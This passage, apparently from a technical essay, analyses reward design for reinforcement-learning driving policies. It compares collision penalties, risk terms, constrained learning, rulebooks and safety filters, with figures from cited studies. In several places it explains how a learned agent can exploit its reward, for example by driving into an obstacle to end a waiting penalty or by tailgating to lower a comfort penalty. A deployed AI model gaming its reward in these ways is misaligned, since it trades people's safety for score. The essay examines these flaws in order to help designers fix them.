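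The NTSB gives no false-alarm rate for Uber's software, so we can't tell whether it was above or below the threshold. If only one alarm in 100,000 was real, limiting braking may have prevented more harm than it caused. Even so, a fixed limit is a crude way to prevent rear-end collisions, because the danger depends on whether another vehicle is close behind. Uber's car had sensors covering all directions, but the limits, as the NTSB describes them, were the same on an empty road as in heavy traffic.

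## Which changes to the reward remove the incentive, and which only move it?

Uber could correct its braking rules by rewriting them, but a designer who finds a similar fault in a learned policy has to change the reward and train again. Most changes only lower the collision risk at which braking becomes worthwhile. A few completely remove one cause, usually the incentive to end the episode early. Others seem correct in theory but make the reward too hard to learn from.

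### Setting the collision penalty

In the earlier stop from 20 m/s, braking cost K = 3.8 in lost comfort and progress, so it was worthwhile only if p·C was greater than 3.8. The same condition gives a way to choose C. If people would accept such a stop to avoid a collision risk of p\*, the penalty should be

C = K/p\*

For a risk of one in 10,000, C is 38,000. Most of K comes from lost progress, so halving the comfort weight lowers K only to 3.1, and C would still have to be 31,000. No finite penalty makes braking worthwhile at every risk. That is acceptable if p\* is a risk that people would ignore.

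A designer can also train policies with several different penalties, measure how each one drives, and choose from the resulting Pareto front. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) plots such a front for safety against efficiency, and reports that a higher collision cost makes the policy more averse to risk. This method measures what the policies do, including their mistakes, but it needs several training runs per penalty, which the merging study lacked. The designer also needs about 3 million test drives without a crash to be fairly sure that a policy crashes less than once in a million drives.

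### Why a very large penalty is hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that rare, very large penalties make the estimates used in training too noisy. Suppose a drive ends in a crash with probability p and then scores −r, and otherwise scores between −1 and 1. The variance of the return is then at least

p·(1 − p)·(r − 1)²

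which is roughly p·r² when crashes are rare and r is large. For crashes to matter as much as everything else in the reward, p·r has to be about 1, so r has to be about 1/p. The variance is then also about 1/p, which means that the noise grows as the policy gets safer.

With one crash in 100,000 drives and a penalty of 100,000, the standard deviation of the return is about 316. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10 million drives, compared with at most 100 if crashes never happened. A batch of 1,000 drives has a 99% chance of containing no crash, in which case it gives no direct information about the penalty. One crash in a batch that size lowers its average return by about 100.

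Designers can reduce the noise by making danger more common in the simulator. Suppose a pedestrian who looks a certain way steps out one time in 10,000 on real roads but one time in ten in training. A penalty of 38 in training then gives the same braking threshold as a penalty of 38,000 on the road, because p·C is 3.8 in both cases. For a car that doesn't brake, the variance of the penalty is about a thousand times lower in training. But the designer has to know how much more common each danger is in training than on the road. If training exaggerates one danger a thousandfold and another only tenfold, the car will accept a hundred times more risk from the second.

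### Penalising risk before contact

A penalty for getting too close gives the agent information on every risky drive, not just on those that end in a crash. It can also change which behaviour is best. Hao did this for the robot arm that had to reach past two pillars it could not sense. Within 80 mm of a pillar, the arm lost

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

at each step, where d is its distance from the pillar's surface in millimetres. Passing at 9.6 mm, the average without this term, would cost 1.16 per step. Passing at 47.9 mm, the average with it, costs 0.24. The saving outweighs the small cost of an extra step or so.

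Hao trained 30 arms with the term and 30 without. When the pillars were almost twice as wide as in training, the arms with the term reached the goal without a collision 89% of the time, compared with 10% for those without it. The term worked in every training run, whereas a collision penalty 50 times larger had worked in only two of ten. The typical arm with the term also stopped colliding sooner, within 15,000 training steps instead of about 127,500.

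The arm's path became 19% longer, and it failed to reach about 6% of its goals even with pillars of the original size. When the weight was doubled, three of ten arms never learned to reach the goal, and when it was halved, the arms collided with the widest pillars 43% of the time. The margin is also a fixed distance learned in one layout, so it would not help if the pillars moved.

For cars, many designers use time-to-collision, the time left before contact if nobody changes speed. A simple penalty based on it can be larger for a safe stop than for a crash. Suppose the reward subtracts a fixed amount for every second that time-to-collision is below 3 seconds. In the example of stopping from 20 m/s within 40 metres, a car that coasts into the obstacle spends 2 seconds below the limit. A car that brakes steadily and stops just short of the obstacle spends 4 seconds below it and gets twice the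 penalty, because its speed and remaining distance shrink together.

Braking at 8 m/s² leaves a 15-metre gap and reduces the time below the limit to 1.8 seconds, so the risk term does encourage the car to brake early and leave room. But it can't replace a collision penalty. With a comfort weight of 0.01 and no collision penalty, the risk term would have to subtract about 7.7 per second before this hard stop scored higher than coasting.

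In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) built a more careful risk term for cars crossing junctions without traffic lights. The first part penalises coming closer than drivers normally do. For cars in line and static obstacles, the second part compares the gap with the car's worst-case stopping distance, which assumes it accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s². For a static obstacle, this distance is 9.7 metres at 6 m/s and 4.1 metres at 3 m/s, so a car can reduce the penalty by slowing down. For cars on crossing paths, the second part uses time-to-collision.

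They trained one version without the risk term and one with it. The figures are percentages of test drives.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without | Collisions, with | Left the road, without | Left the road, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 1.0 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 12.8 |

The collision rate fell by an average of 21 percentage points, which Abouelazm and colleagues report as 21%. But cars left the road more often, perhaps while avoiding other cars, so the combined rate of collisions and road departures fell by only 11.5 points. Collision rates remained so high that the policies must have been far from the best possible, so the experiment is better evidence about learning than about which behaviour the reward favours.

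A third version in the experiment had neither the risk term nor the terms for comfort, lane-keeping and steady speed. Adding the last three together lowered the collision rate from 42.5% to 35.5% in light traffic and hardly changed it in the densest traffic. This suggests that a comfort term can be harmless when its weight is small (here 1/16, compared with 1 for progress) and other terms are useful.

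One reason for adding the risk term was that a car stuck behind an obstacle may drive into it to escape the penalty for waiting. With the published weights, the new reward doesn't fully remove that incentive. A stationary car loses 0.125 per step for missing its desired speed of 4 m/s, while a car that rolls into the obstacle at 1 m/s loses about 29. Without discounting, the total waiting penalty exceeds the collision penalty after about 233 steps, or sooner if the car is close enough to incur a risk penalty as well. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total waiting penalty could never exceed 12.5, and the incentive would disappear.

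*How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) studies a line of three vehicles in which the first makes an emergency stop, the last brakes as hard as it can after a delay, and a policy controls the middle one. The reward penalises jerk, short gaps, low time-to-collision and the severity of any impact, and adds a bonus for avoiding collisions altogether. The vehicles start only 5 to 10 metres apart, so many collisions are unavoidable.

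| Middle vehicle's braking | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Constant, chosen by a formula | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned policy, or the formula if it predicts less harm | 59–60% | 5.6–5.7 |

Harm here depends on the vehicles' masses and the square of the speed difference at impact. Braking as hard as possible did worst because the vehicle behind ran into the middle one, so a reward that always favoured the hardest braking would be wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't test the policy without the risk terms, so the results don't show whether those terms helped. As printed, their time-to-collision term penalises a widening gap more than a closing one. With a time scale of 1 second, the penalty is 0.12 for a gap that would close in 2 seconds and 0.88 for one widening at the same rate. Their software may use a corrected version.

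### Reducing the comfort term in danger

A more direct remedy is to make hard braking cheaper when the car needs it. Let D be a danger signal that runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (about to crash), and let the comfort term subtract

w·(1 − D)·a²

for every second of braking. No published driving study seems to have tested this, but Abouelazm and colleagues use a suitable signal in their risk term for crossing cars:

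D = −log₁₀(TTC/7)

where TTC is the time-to-collision in seconds. They limit D to the range from 0 to 1, so it is 0 at 7 seconds or more and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

In the stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres, this would reduce the comfort penalty for braking from 1 to 0.17. But the car would still lose progress and have to speed up again, so K would fall only from 3.8 to 3.0. At a one-in-ten risk, the collision penalty would have to be more than 30 instead of 38. Even with no comfort term, it would have to be more than 24.

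The discount also weakens the incentive to brake early. Without it, the comfort penalty for a gentle stop that begins 200 metres away is 0.8 smaller than the penalty for the stop in 40 metres. With this danger signal, the difference is only 0.03.

If D is too high when nothing is wrong, the reward barely penalizes needless hard braking, which may lead another vehicle to hit the car from behind. If D is too low, the original incentive returns. Time-to-collision is a poor basis for D when a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, because the pedestrian isn't yet on a collision course. A simulator could set D from what the pedestrian does next, but the car has to decide before then. If the pedestrian steps out in only one run in ten, an early stop would still incur the full comfort penalty in the other nine.

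The agent may also be able to raise D on purpose. Suppose D depends on the distance to the car ahead. In the earlier stop-and-go traffic, the car gained 0.01 per step for progress and lost 0.03 for changing speed. If it followed closely enough to keep D at 1, it would avoid the comfort penalty and gain 0.01 per step instead of losing 0.02, so the reward would favour tailgating.

To prevent this, the designer can also subtract k·D per second, with k at least as large as the comfort penalty for the hardest braking. For w = 0.01 and braking at up to 8 m/s², k has to be at least 0.64. Creating danger then never reduces the comfort penalty by more than the extra term adds, and a car that meets danger it did not create still gets a smaller comfort penalty for braking. But the extra term is another negative reward, so it also increases the agent's incentive to end the episode.

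Some smoothness terms can leave an agent free to avoid obstacles even without a danger signal. Hao's arm loses reward for changing the size of its commands but not their direction, so it can steer around a pillar at a constant speed without a smoothness penalty. This wouldn't help a car that has no room to steer.

### Multiplying progress by comfort

Jaeger and colleagues avoid adding comfort to the reward. At each step, their car receives

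r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a whole route is worth at most 100. Each factor p is between 0 and 1, and most fall below 1 when the car breaks a rule, for example by speeding. The comfort factor is 1 − n/12, where n is the number of limits the car has broken, out of six on acceleration, jerk and turning. This factor never falls below 0.5, because an untrained car can't avoid rough driving and would otherwise earn nothing. A collision ends the episode and subtracts T = 1.

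This removes the incentive to crash on purpose, because every step before the end earns zero or more and a crash scores −1.

Risking an uncertain collision can still earn more reward on average than avoiding it. In CARLA, a comfort violation reduces the reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. For a car on a 1 km route at 16.4 km/h, the trained policy's average speed, future progress adds about 4.6 to the return at the published discount factor of 0.99, so an immediate crash would reduce the return by about 5.6. Suppose the car can avoid a possible crash with a quick hard stop that breaks two jerk limits and delays it by 5 seconds. The delay and the comfort factor together reduce the return by about 2.3, so driving on has the higher expected return whenever the collision risk is below about 41%. Without the comfort factor, the threshold would be 32%.

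These thresholds are much too high for a real car, mostly because of the short horizon and the small T rather than comfort. They matter less once a pedestrian is clearly in the way, because the risk is then close to 100% and stopping scores higher.

In tests on 36 CARLA routes, the policy scored 64 out of 100 on a measure that combines route completion and infractions. Roach, an earlier learned driver, scored 22, Think2Drive scored 7, and a planner with hand-written rules scored 73. The new policy hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. But it trained for 300 million steps, compared with Roach's 10 million, so the improvement over Roach can't all be attributed to the reward.

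In a fairer comparison, agents trained with each reward for the same number of steps. With small batches of 256 steps, Roach's reward scored 34 and the new, simpler reward scored 21. With batches of 1,024, the simpler reward scored 38 and Roach's scored only 2, because on many routes the cars got stuck in a policy of not driving. The simpler reward gives less guidance on how to drive, so it needs more data per update, but it has fewer bad policies for training to get stuck in.

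Episodes on nuPlan always last 15 seconds, and a car could finish its route before the end. After that it had no reward left to lose, and the policies drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers fixed this by making 60 of the 100 available points a steady bonus for every step without a crash or other terminal failure. The bonus also gives cars that haven't finished a stronger incentive to avoid crashing. Suppose a car halfway through an episode can brake hard to avoid a possible collision, but doing so breaks three comfort limits, and each violation counts against the car until the episode ends. Ignoring discounting and lost progress, braking earns more reward on average when the collision risk is above about 25% without the bonus, or about 10% with it.

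They also trained a nuPlan version whose reward adds the comfort, time-to-collision and speed-limit terms to progress instead of multiplying progress by them. With twice as much training, it passed the comfort check 97% of the time instead of 89%, and its collision score barely changed. In preliminary CARLA tests, the additive reward led to worse driving because a car could earn points for comfort and safety by standing still. In nuPlan, each car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it can't learn to never set off.

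### Shaping that can't change the best policy

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that designers can add one kind of term to any reward without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over an episode, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so almost everything cancels. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, what remains depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

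A jerk penalty adds up over a braking manoeuvre, whereas a potential-based penalty on acceleration can cancel. Suppose a cruising car brakes at 8 m/s² and later releases the brake. With a potential of −w·abs(a) and no discounting, the car loses 8w when it brakes and gets 8w back when it releases the brake. A penalty of w times absolute jerk subtracts 8w both times, for a total of 16w, while a car that coasts into the obstacle loses nothing. The jerk penalty can therefore make hitting the obstacle score higher than braking.

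The theorem's converse, as *Robusta* (2021) restates it, is that for any added term that isn't potential-based, there is some task in which the term makes every optimal policy wrong. So we can't rule out in advance that a jerk penalty will do harm, though it may not do so in every task.

Researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to terms that depend on the agent's actions, such as jerk. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), an agent trained with an action-dependent potential must add that potential back when it chooses an action, or its choices may no longer be optimal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and a later finding that the conversion can change the best policy. PIES, a safer alternative, gradually shrinks the added term to zero by the end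 of training, whereas ANYmal's curriculum increases the penalty during training.

These methods suit a smoothness term that is only there to help the agent learn. They can't help a designer who wants a smoother ride for its own sake, because a term that leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't make it smoother. Similarly, Hao rejected potential-based shaping because the distance term was meant to change the best path.

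Potentials may be more useful for progress. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. If the potential is the number of metres covered, again without discounting, a car that crashes after 500 metres has gained 500, but the final step subtracts all 500 and leaves only the collision penalty. The crash then scores lower than staying parked, unlike in most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested. The final step also cancels the progress reward of a car that arrives safely, so the designer has to add a separate reward for arriving. The collision penalty still has to be large enough compared with that reward.

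### Weights that can change after training

Some recent policies take the reward weights as inputs, so the user can choose the trade-off between comfort and collisions after training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained with random reward weights, like the Tartu policy of Sisask and colleagues.

The penalty for a collision is c + 0.1 × speed, where c is between 0 and 3 in training. Accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s² incurs a penalty of up to 0.05 per step, as does a jerk above 5 m/s³. After training, Rowe and colleagues set both weights to their maximum for driving, as part of a "careful-driver" setting.

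Even at this setting, a hard stop doesn't always score higher than driving on. Stopping from 10 m/s at 4.5 m/s² takes about seven steps of 0.3 seconds and adds a comfort penalty of about 0.4. A collision at 10 m/s adds a penalty of 4, if the penalty is applied only once, and the car also loses the reward of 1 for reaching its goal. Ignoring delay and discounting, the hard stop scores higher when the collision risk is above about 8%. Braking at less than 3 m/s² with low jerk has no comfort penalty, so the reward at least favours stopping early and gently when there is room.

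Adjustable weights therefore don't remove the incentive, but they let a user reduce it without retraining, for example by setting the comfort weight to zero. The training ranges limit how far the user can go. A policy trained only on collision weights up to 3 may not respond sensibly to a weight of 300. Some combinations are rare even within the training ranges. Only 1% of the simulated cars had both weights in the top tenth, where the careful setting lies.

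As with the Tartu policy, a researcher could also change only the comfort weight and count the collisions. But the network may have learned some settings better than others, so a rise in collisions at a high comfort weight wouldn't prove that colliding was the best choice.

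## Can safety be taken out of the trade-off altogether?

Safety can't be taken out of the trade-off completely. The remedies in the last section still combine comfort and collisions into one number, so enough comfort can make up for some risk. Other designs try to prevent this by limiting harm, ranking safety first, checking each action separately or keeping smoothness out of the reward. These designs can make the trade-off easier to see and control, but some risk remains. How much depends on a limit the designer chooses or on how well a model matches the real car and road.

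### A limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps collisions out of the reward and puts a limit on them instead:

maximise R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ B

Here π is the policy, R is its expected return from progress and comfort, H is its average harm per drive, and B is the most harm the designer allows. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes the most common way to solve this problem, which is to train the policy to maximise

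R(π) − λ·(H(π) − B)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(H(π) − B))

where η sets the size of each change. Harm above the limit raises λ, and harm below it lowers λ. Since λ·B is the same for every policy, the policy is in effect training on an ordinary reward with a collision penalty of λ. The multiplier is a collision penalty that the algorithm tunes automatically.

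In the earlier stop from 20 m/s, braking lowers the reward for comfort and progress by 3.8 and prevents a one-in-ten risk of collision. Suppose every drive contains one such encounter, B is 0.01 (one collision per 100 drives), η is 100, and the policy adapts fully to each new λ. At first λ is 0 and the car doesn't brake, so each update raises λ by 100 × (0.1 − 0.01), or 9. After five updates λ is 45, and braking scores higher because the expected penalty for not braking is 4.5. Each update then lowers λ by 1 until it drops below 38 and the car stops braking. The next update raises λ by 9 and the car brakes again. From then on, the cycle repeats every ten updates.

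So λ fluctuates around 38, the collision-penalty threshold calculated earlier. If the designer doubles the comfort weight, braking reduces the reward by 5.2 and λ fluctuates around 52 instead, but the average collision rate stays the same. The main advantage over a fixed penalty is that a badly chosen comfort weight no longer changes the total harm.

But the car still fails to brake in one round out of ten, which brings its collision rate to exactly the 1% that the limit allows. If encounters differ, the car takes risks where avoiding a collision would most reduce comfort and progress. It therefore still trades safety for comfort, though the limit caps the total risk.

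Training is hard when the limit is very strict. If B is one collision per million drives and each update uses 1,000 drives, a batch with one collision raises λ about a thousand times as much as a collision-free batch lowers it. The same noise makes very large collision penalties hard to learn from.

An average also lets careful driving in one place offset dangerous driving in another. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method called feasible actor-critic, which gives each situation its own multiplier. Expected harm must then stay within the limit in every situation, though some risk is still allowed in each.

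*CRLLK* (2025) applied constrained learning to lane keeping, with one multiplier for leaving the lane and another for collisions. In simulation and real-world tests, it improved on traditional approaches in distance travelled, lane deviations and collision avoidance, none of which measures ride smoothness.

### Ranking safety first

A designer can also rank safety above comfort, so that no amount of comfort makes up for a worse result on safety. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, which nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule gives an outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a rulebook ranks the rules, though some can be left unranked relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked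 rule that x breaks less.

If the rules form a single ranked list, the comparison is lexicographic, so a lower rule matters only when all the higher ones tie. With collisions above comfort, a hard stop always ranks above a gentle collision. One suggested collision rule measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so it also favours braking when a collision is unavoidable. The driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) also ranks collision avoidance above passenger comfort in an example of how groups of rules relate.

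A weighted sum can't generally reproduce a ranking in which comfort only breaks ties in collision risk. Suppose two plans differ in comfort by at most 1. If their collision risks are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, any collision weight more than 100 times the comfort weight gives the same order as the ranking. If the risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight always does. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by rounding each cost into steps and packing the steps into one number, with the most important cost in the leading digits. Plans whose collision costs round to the same step then tie, and the less important costs decide between them.

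Unless risks are rounded, actions rarely tie on safety, because almost every action carries a slightly different risk. Driving at 9 m/s is usually a little safer than driving at 10, and staying parked is safer still. Under a strict ranking, comfort and progress might therefore never affect the choice of action.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a car driving at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Someone may step into the road, and this becomes more likely if the car slows down, because pedestrians may think it is giving way.

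| Plan | Chance of a collision | Expected squared impact speed (m²/s²) | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down at 1 m/s² | 1% | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Stop at 4.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

If the car may not accept any collision risk, only the last two plans remain. Lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and comfort, so the car brakes to a stop, although the pedestrians would stay on the pavement 98% of the time. Wongpiromsarn's answer is to count only the risk above a threshold:

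violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

If the threshold for the chance of a collision is 0.1%, the best plan is to keep going, because that breaks no other rule. But a car that passed 1,000 such groups would hit someone once on average. The threshold therefore brings the trade-off back, though people can judge a threshold more easily than a reward weight.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues apply the same idea to learned policies. One of their algorithms estimates the future return for each goal separately. In each situation, it keeps the actions whose safety estimate is within a tolerance τ of the best, then uses the next goal to choose among them. They prove that, under certain conditions, the loss on the top goal, here safety, eventually stays within τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001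 collisions per decision could therefore add as much as 0.1 collisions to the discounted total.

Their tests show two ways ranking can go wrong. In a grid with unsafe squares, where chance sometimes moves the agent, this algorithm was the safest of those tested but earned no reward. At a simulated road intersection, every algorithm collided about as often as a random agent but still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the algorithm moves on to the second goal when the first is too hard, but it would be dangerous in a real car.

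### A planner with safety weighted far above comfort

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that approximates a ranking by using very different weights. The planner calculates a new three-second plan ten times a second rather than following a learned policy. It penalises squared violations, with weights of 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for traffic rules, 100 for comfort and 1 for keeping a following distance.

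Exceeding a comfort limit by 1 m/s² adds a penalty of 100 per step, the same as coming about 0.2 mm too close to another vehicle when the required distance is 3 metres. At these weights, the planner will accept very little extra risk for comfort. The table shows the share of time steps in which the planner and a replay of the human driver's path each complied, across 150 recorded scenes.

| Rule | Planner | Human replay |
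|---|---|---|
| At least 0.6 m from other vehicles | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| At least 0.6 m from pedestrians and cyclists | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| On the drivable surface | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Jerk along the road within 5 m/s³ | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Braking within 2.4 m/s² | 97.0% | 99.9% |

The planner drove less smoothly than the human and kept clear of other road users about as well. The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and the replayed human couldn't react to the simulated traffic. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four groups the same weight, average compliance with the safety and traffic rules fell from 0.04 percentage points below the human's to 0.91 below. Raising all four weights to 10⁸ lowered compliance slightly further, so the order of the weights mattered more than their size.

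In practice, the planner's braking limit ranks above safety. The planner can never brake harder than 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 25 metres at 8 m/s².

Gupta and Klusch's *HyLEAR* combines ranked rules with a learned policy. The rules choose one of three paths, treating risk below a threshold as acceptable. The policy sets the speed, and it still trained on an ordinary sum of rewards. In dangerous scenes based largely on German pedestrian accidents, the car crashed 19.9% of the time, compared with 21.4% for a similar learner without the rules or a planner's help in training. Its comfort score was 1.06, compared with 0.26 for the other learner, but that score reflects how risky the ride feels to a passenger as well as how smooth it is.

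### Learning the value of collisions separately

To rank actions by safety first, an agent needs a separate estimate of collision risk. A newer version of LeTS-Drive, the system for driving through crowds, learns such an estimate but doesn't use it for ranking. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) explains that the expected return changes abruptly near a collision, which makes it hard for a network to learn. Cai and Hsu therefore train one estimate for speed and smoothness and another for collisions, then add them together.

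Because the planner adds the separate estimates together, the best action is the same as with a single accurate estimate. The trade-off remains, but this reward's weights make it mild. A collision at the top speed of 6 m/s carries a penalty of 36,500. Stopping from that speed and setting off again takes 12 steps and reduces the reward by 24 for lost speed and 0.6 for smoothness, ignoring discounting and any wait. Stopping is worthwhile if the collision risk is above about one in 1,500, and removing the smoothness term would hardly change that threshold.

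In new crowds on the training map, the planner with learned estimates came within 0.33 seconds of a collision in 0.57% to 0.66% of time steps, depending on how it was trained, compared with 1% for the same kind of planner without them. The planner with learned estimates also drove more slowly, at 2.7 to 3.0 m/s instead of 3.5 m/s. Cai and Hsu report no smoothness figures. Their comparison also tests the learned estimates as a whole, so it doesn't show what separating them contributed.

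### Checking every action

A safety filter leaves the reward unchanged and checks each action before the car carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a filter called a shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield replaces any action that could lead to a violation the agent can't then prevent.

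A control barrier function does something similar for continuous motion. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance to it, v the speed and A the hardest braking available. The safety margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2A)

The filter doesn't let this margin shrink faster than α·h per second, where α is a constant that the designer chooses. If the car brakes at a, the margin shrinks at v·(1 − a/A), so the condition becomes

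a ≥ A·(1 − α·h/v)

For a car travelling at 20 m/s with A = 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the margin at 45 metres from the obstacle is 20 metres, and the filter requires no braking. If the car is still doing 20 m/s at 40 metres, it must brake at 2 m/s² or more. At the same speed, the required braking rises to 6 m/s² at 30 metres and to the car's maximum of 8 m/s² at 25 metres. As long as the condition holds, the margin can approach zero but never fall below it, so the car doesn't hit the obstacle, whatever comfort weight the policy trained with.

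This guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 metres. At 45 metres from the obstacle, the filter wouldn't yet have made the car brake, but even if the car braked as hard as it could from there, it would hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Delays in the brakes also use up part of the margin.

The filter also has to detect the obstacle and predict that it will be in the way. A filter that relied on the same predictions as Uber's software in Tempe would have stayed inactive until the last moments before the crash. If the filter assumed that any pedestrian might step out at any time, the car would crawl past every pavement with people on it, which is the same problem that strict ranking has.

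Some safety filters rely on a learned model. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a safety layer that estimates how each part of an action changes the expected harm, then makes the smallest correction that brings the estimated harm within a limit. If the estimated harm of the policy's action is 0.06 over the limit and each extra 1 m/s² of braking lowers it by 0.02, the layer adds 3 m/s² of braking. If these estimates are wrong, the layer adds too much or too little.

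A filter can also encourage late braking, depending on what the comfort term measures. If the term penalises only the policy's own commands, the filter's braking incurs no penalty, and the best-scoring policy may leave all hard braking to the filter. If the term penalises the car's actual motion, it encourages the policy to brake early and gently so that the filter never has to intervene.

### Smoothing outside the reward

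Designers can also make the policy itself smoother. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues do this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a method called CAPS. It leaves the reward alone and adds two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

w₁·‖π(s′) − π(s)‖ + w₂·‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖

Here s is a situation, s′ is the one that follows it, and s̃ is a slightly altered copy of s. The first penalty discourages abrupt changes in action over time, and the second discourages different actions in nearly identical situations. Since neither is part of the return, they give the agent no reason to end an episode early. But the first penalty also discourages the abrupt change in action that a safe policy has to make when a pedestrian steps out. With a large enough w₁, the car may brake too late or too weakly.

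A low-pass filter smooths the commands after the policy has chosen them. When the policy asks for braking at A, a simple filter delivers

A·(1 − e^(−t/T))

after t seconds, where T is the filter's time constant. For a stop that lasts much longer than T, this adds about v·T − A·T²/2 to the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, with A = 8 m/s² and T = 0.3 seconds, the stop takes 30.6 metres instead of 25. If the obstacle is 25 metres away, the car hits it at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

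The hard limits on acceleration and jerk that Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested in 2026 also keep smoothness out of the reward. Without limits, their cars exceeded even the looser of the two sets in more than a quarter of time steps. Enforcing the limits almost eliminated violations, but collisions more than tripled. Under the loose limits, the best-performing version still accelerated or braked harder than the limits for seated passengers allow about 74% of the time.

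They also tried to give the policy finer control within the limits. Clipping its commands makes many of the 91 actions identical at high speed, so they instead spread all 91 across the range allowed at that moment. The collision rate barely changed under the loose limits (1.65% instead of 1.68%) and was slightly higher under the tight ones (2.27% instead of 2.12%). Finer control therefore didn't make up for the manoeuvres that the limits ruled out.

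In an emergency, a comfort penalty has an advantage over a hard comfort limit because it lets the policy make a rough manoeuvre when the benefit is large enough. A hard limit constrains the wrong quantity and effectively ranks comfort above safety, as Uber's jerk limit did in Tempe.

The order of the components also matters. Suppose a barrier filter commands 6 m/s² of braking at 30 metres, and that command then passes through the low-pass filter. After a tenth of a second, the car is braking at only 1.7 m/s², which is too little to meet the barrier condition. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner has a similar weakness, because after it chooses an action, a final step limits sideways acceleration to 2.8 m/s² and sideways jerk to 2.5 m/s³. Under both limits, a car driving straight takes about 1.3 seconds to move 1 metre sideways, compared with 0.8 seconds under the acceleration limit alone.

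A designer can avoid this by putting the safety filter last, so that nothing weakens its commands, though its interventions may then be rough. Or the filter can allow for the delay by subtracting v·T from its margin. In the example, that reserves an extra 6 metres, so the car starts braking earlier.
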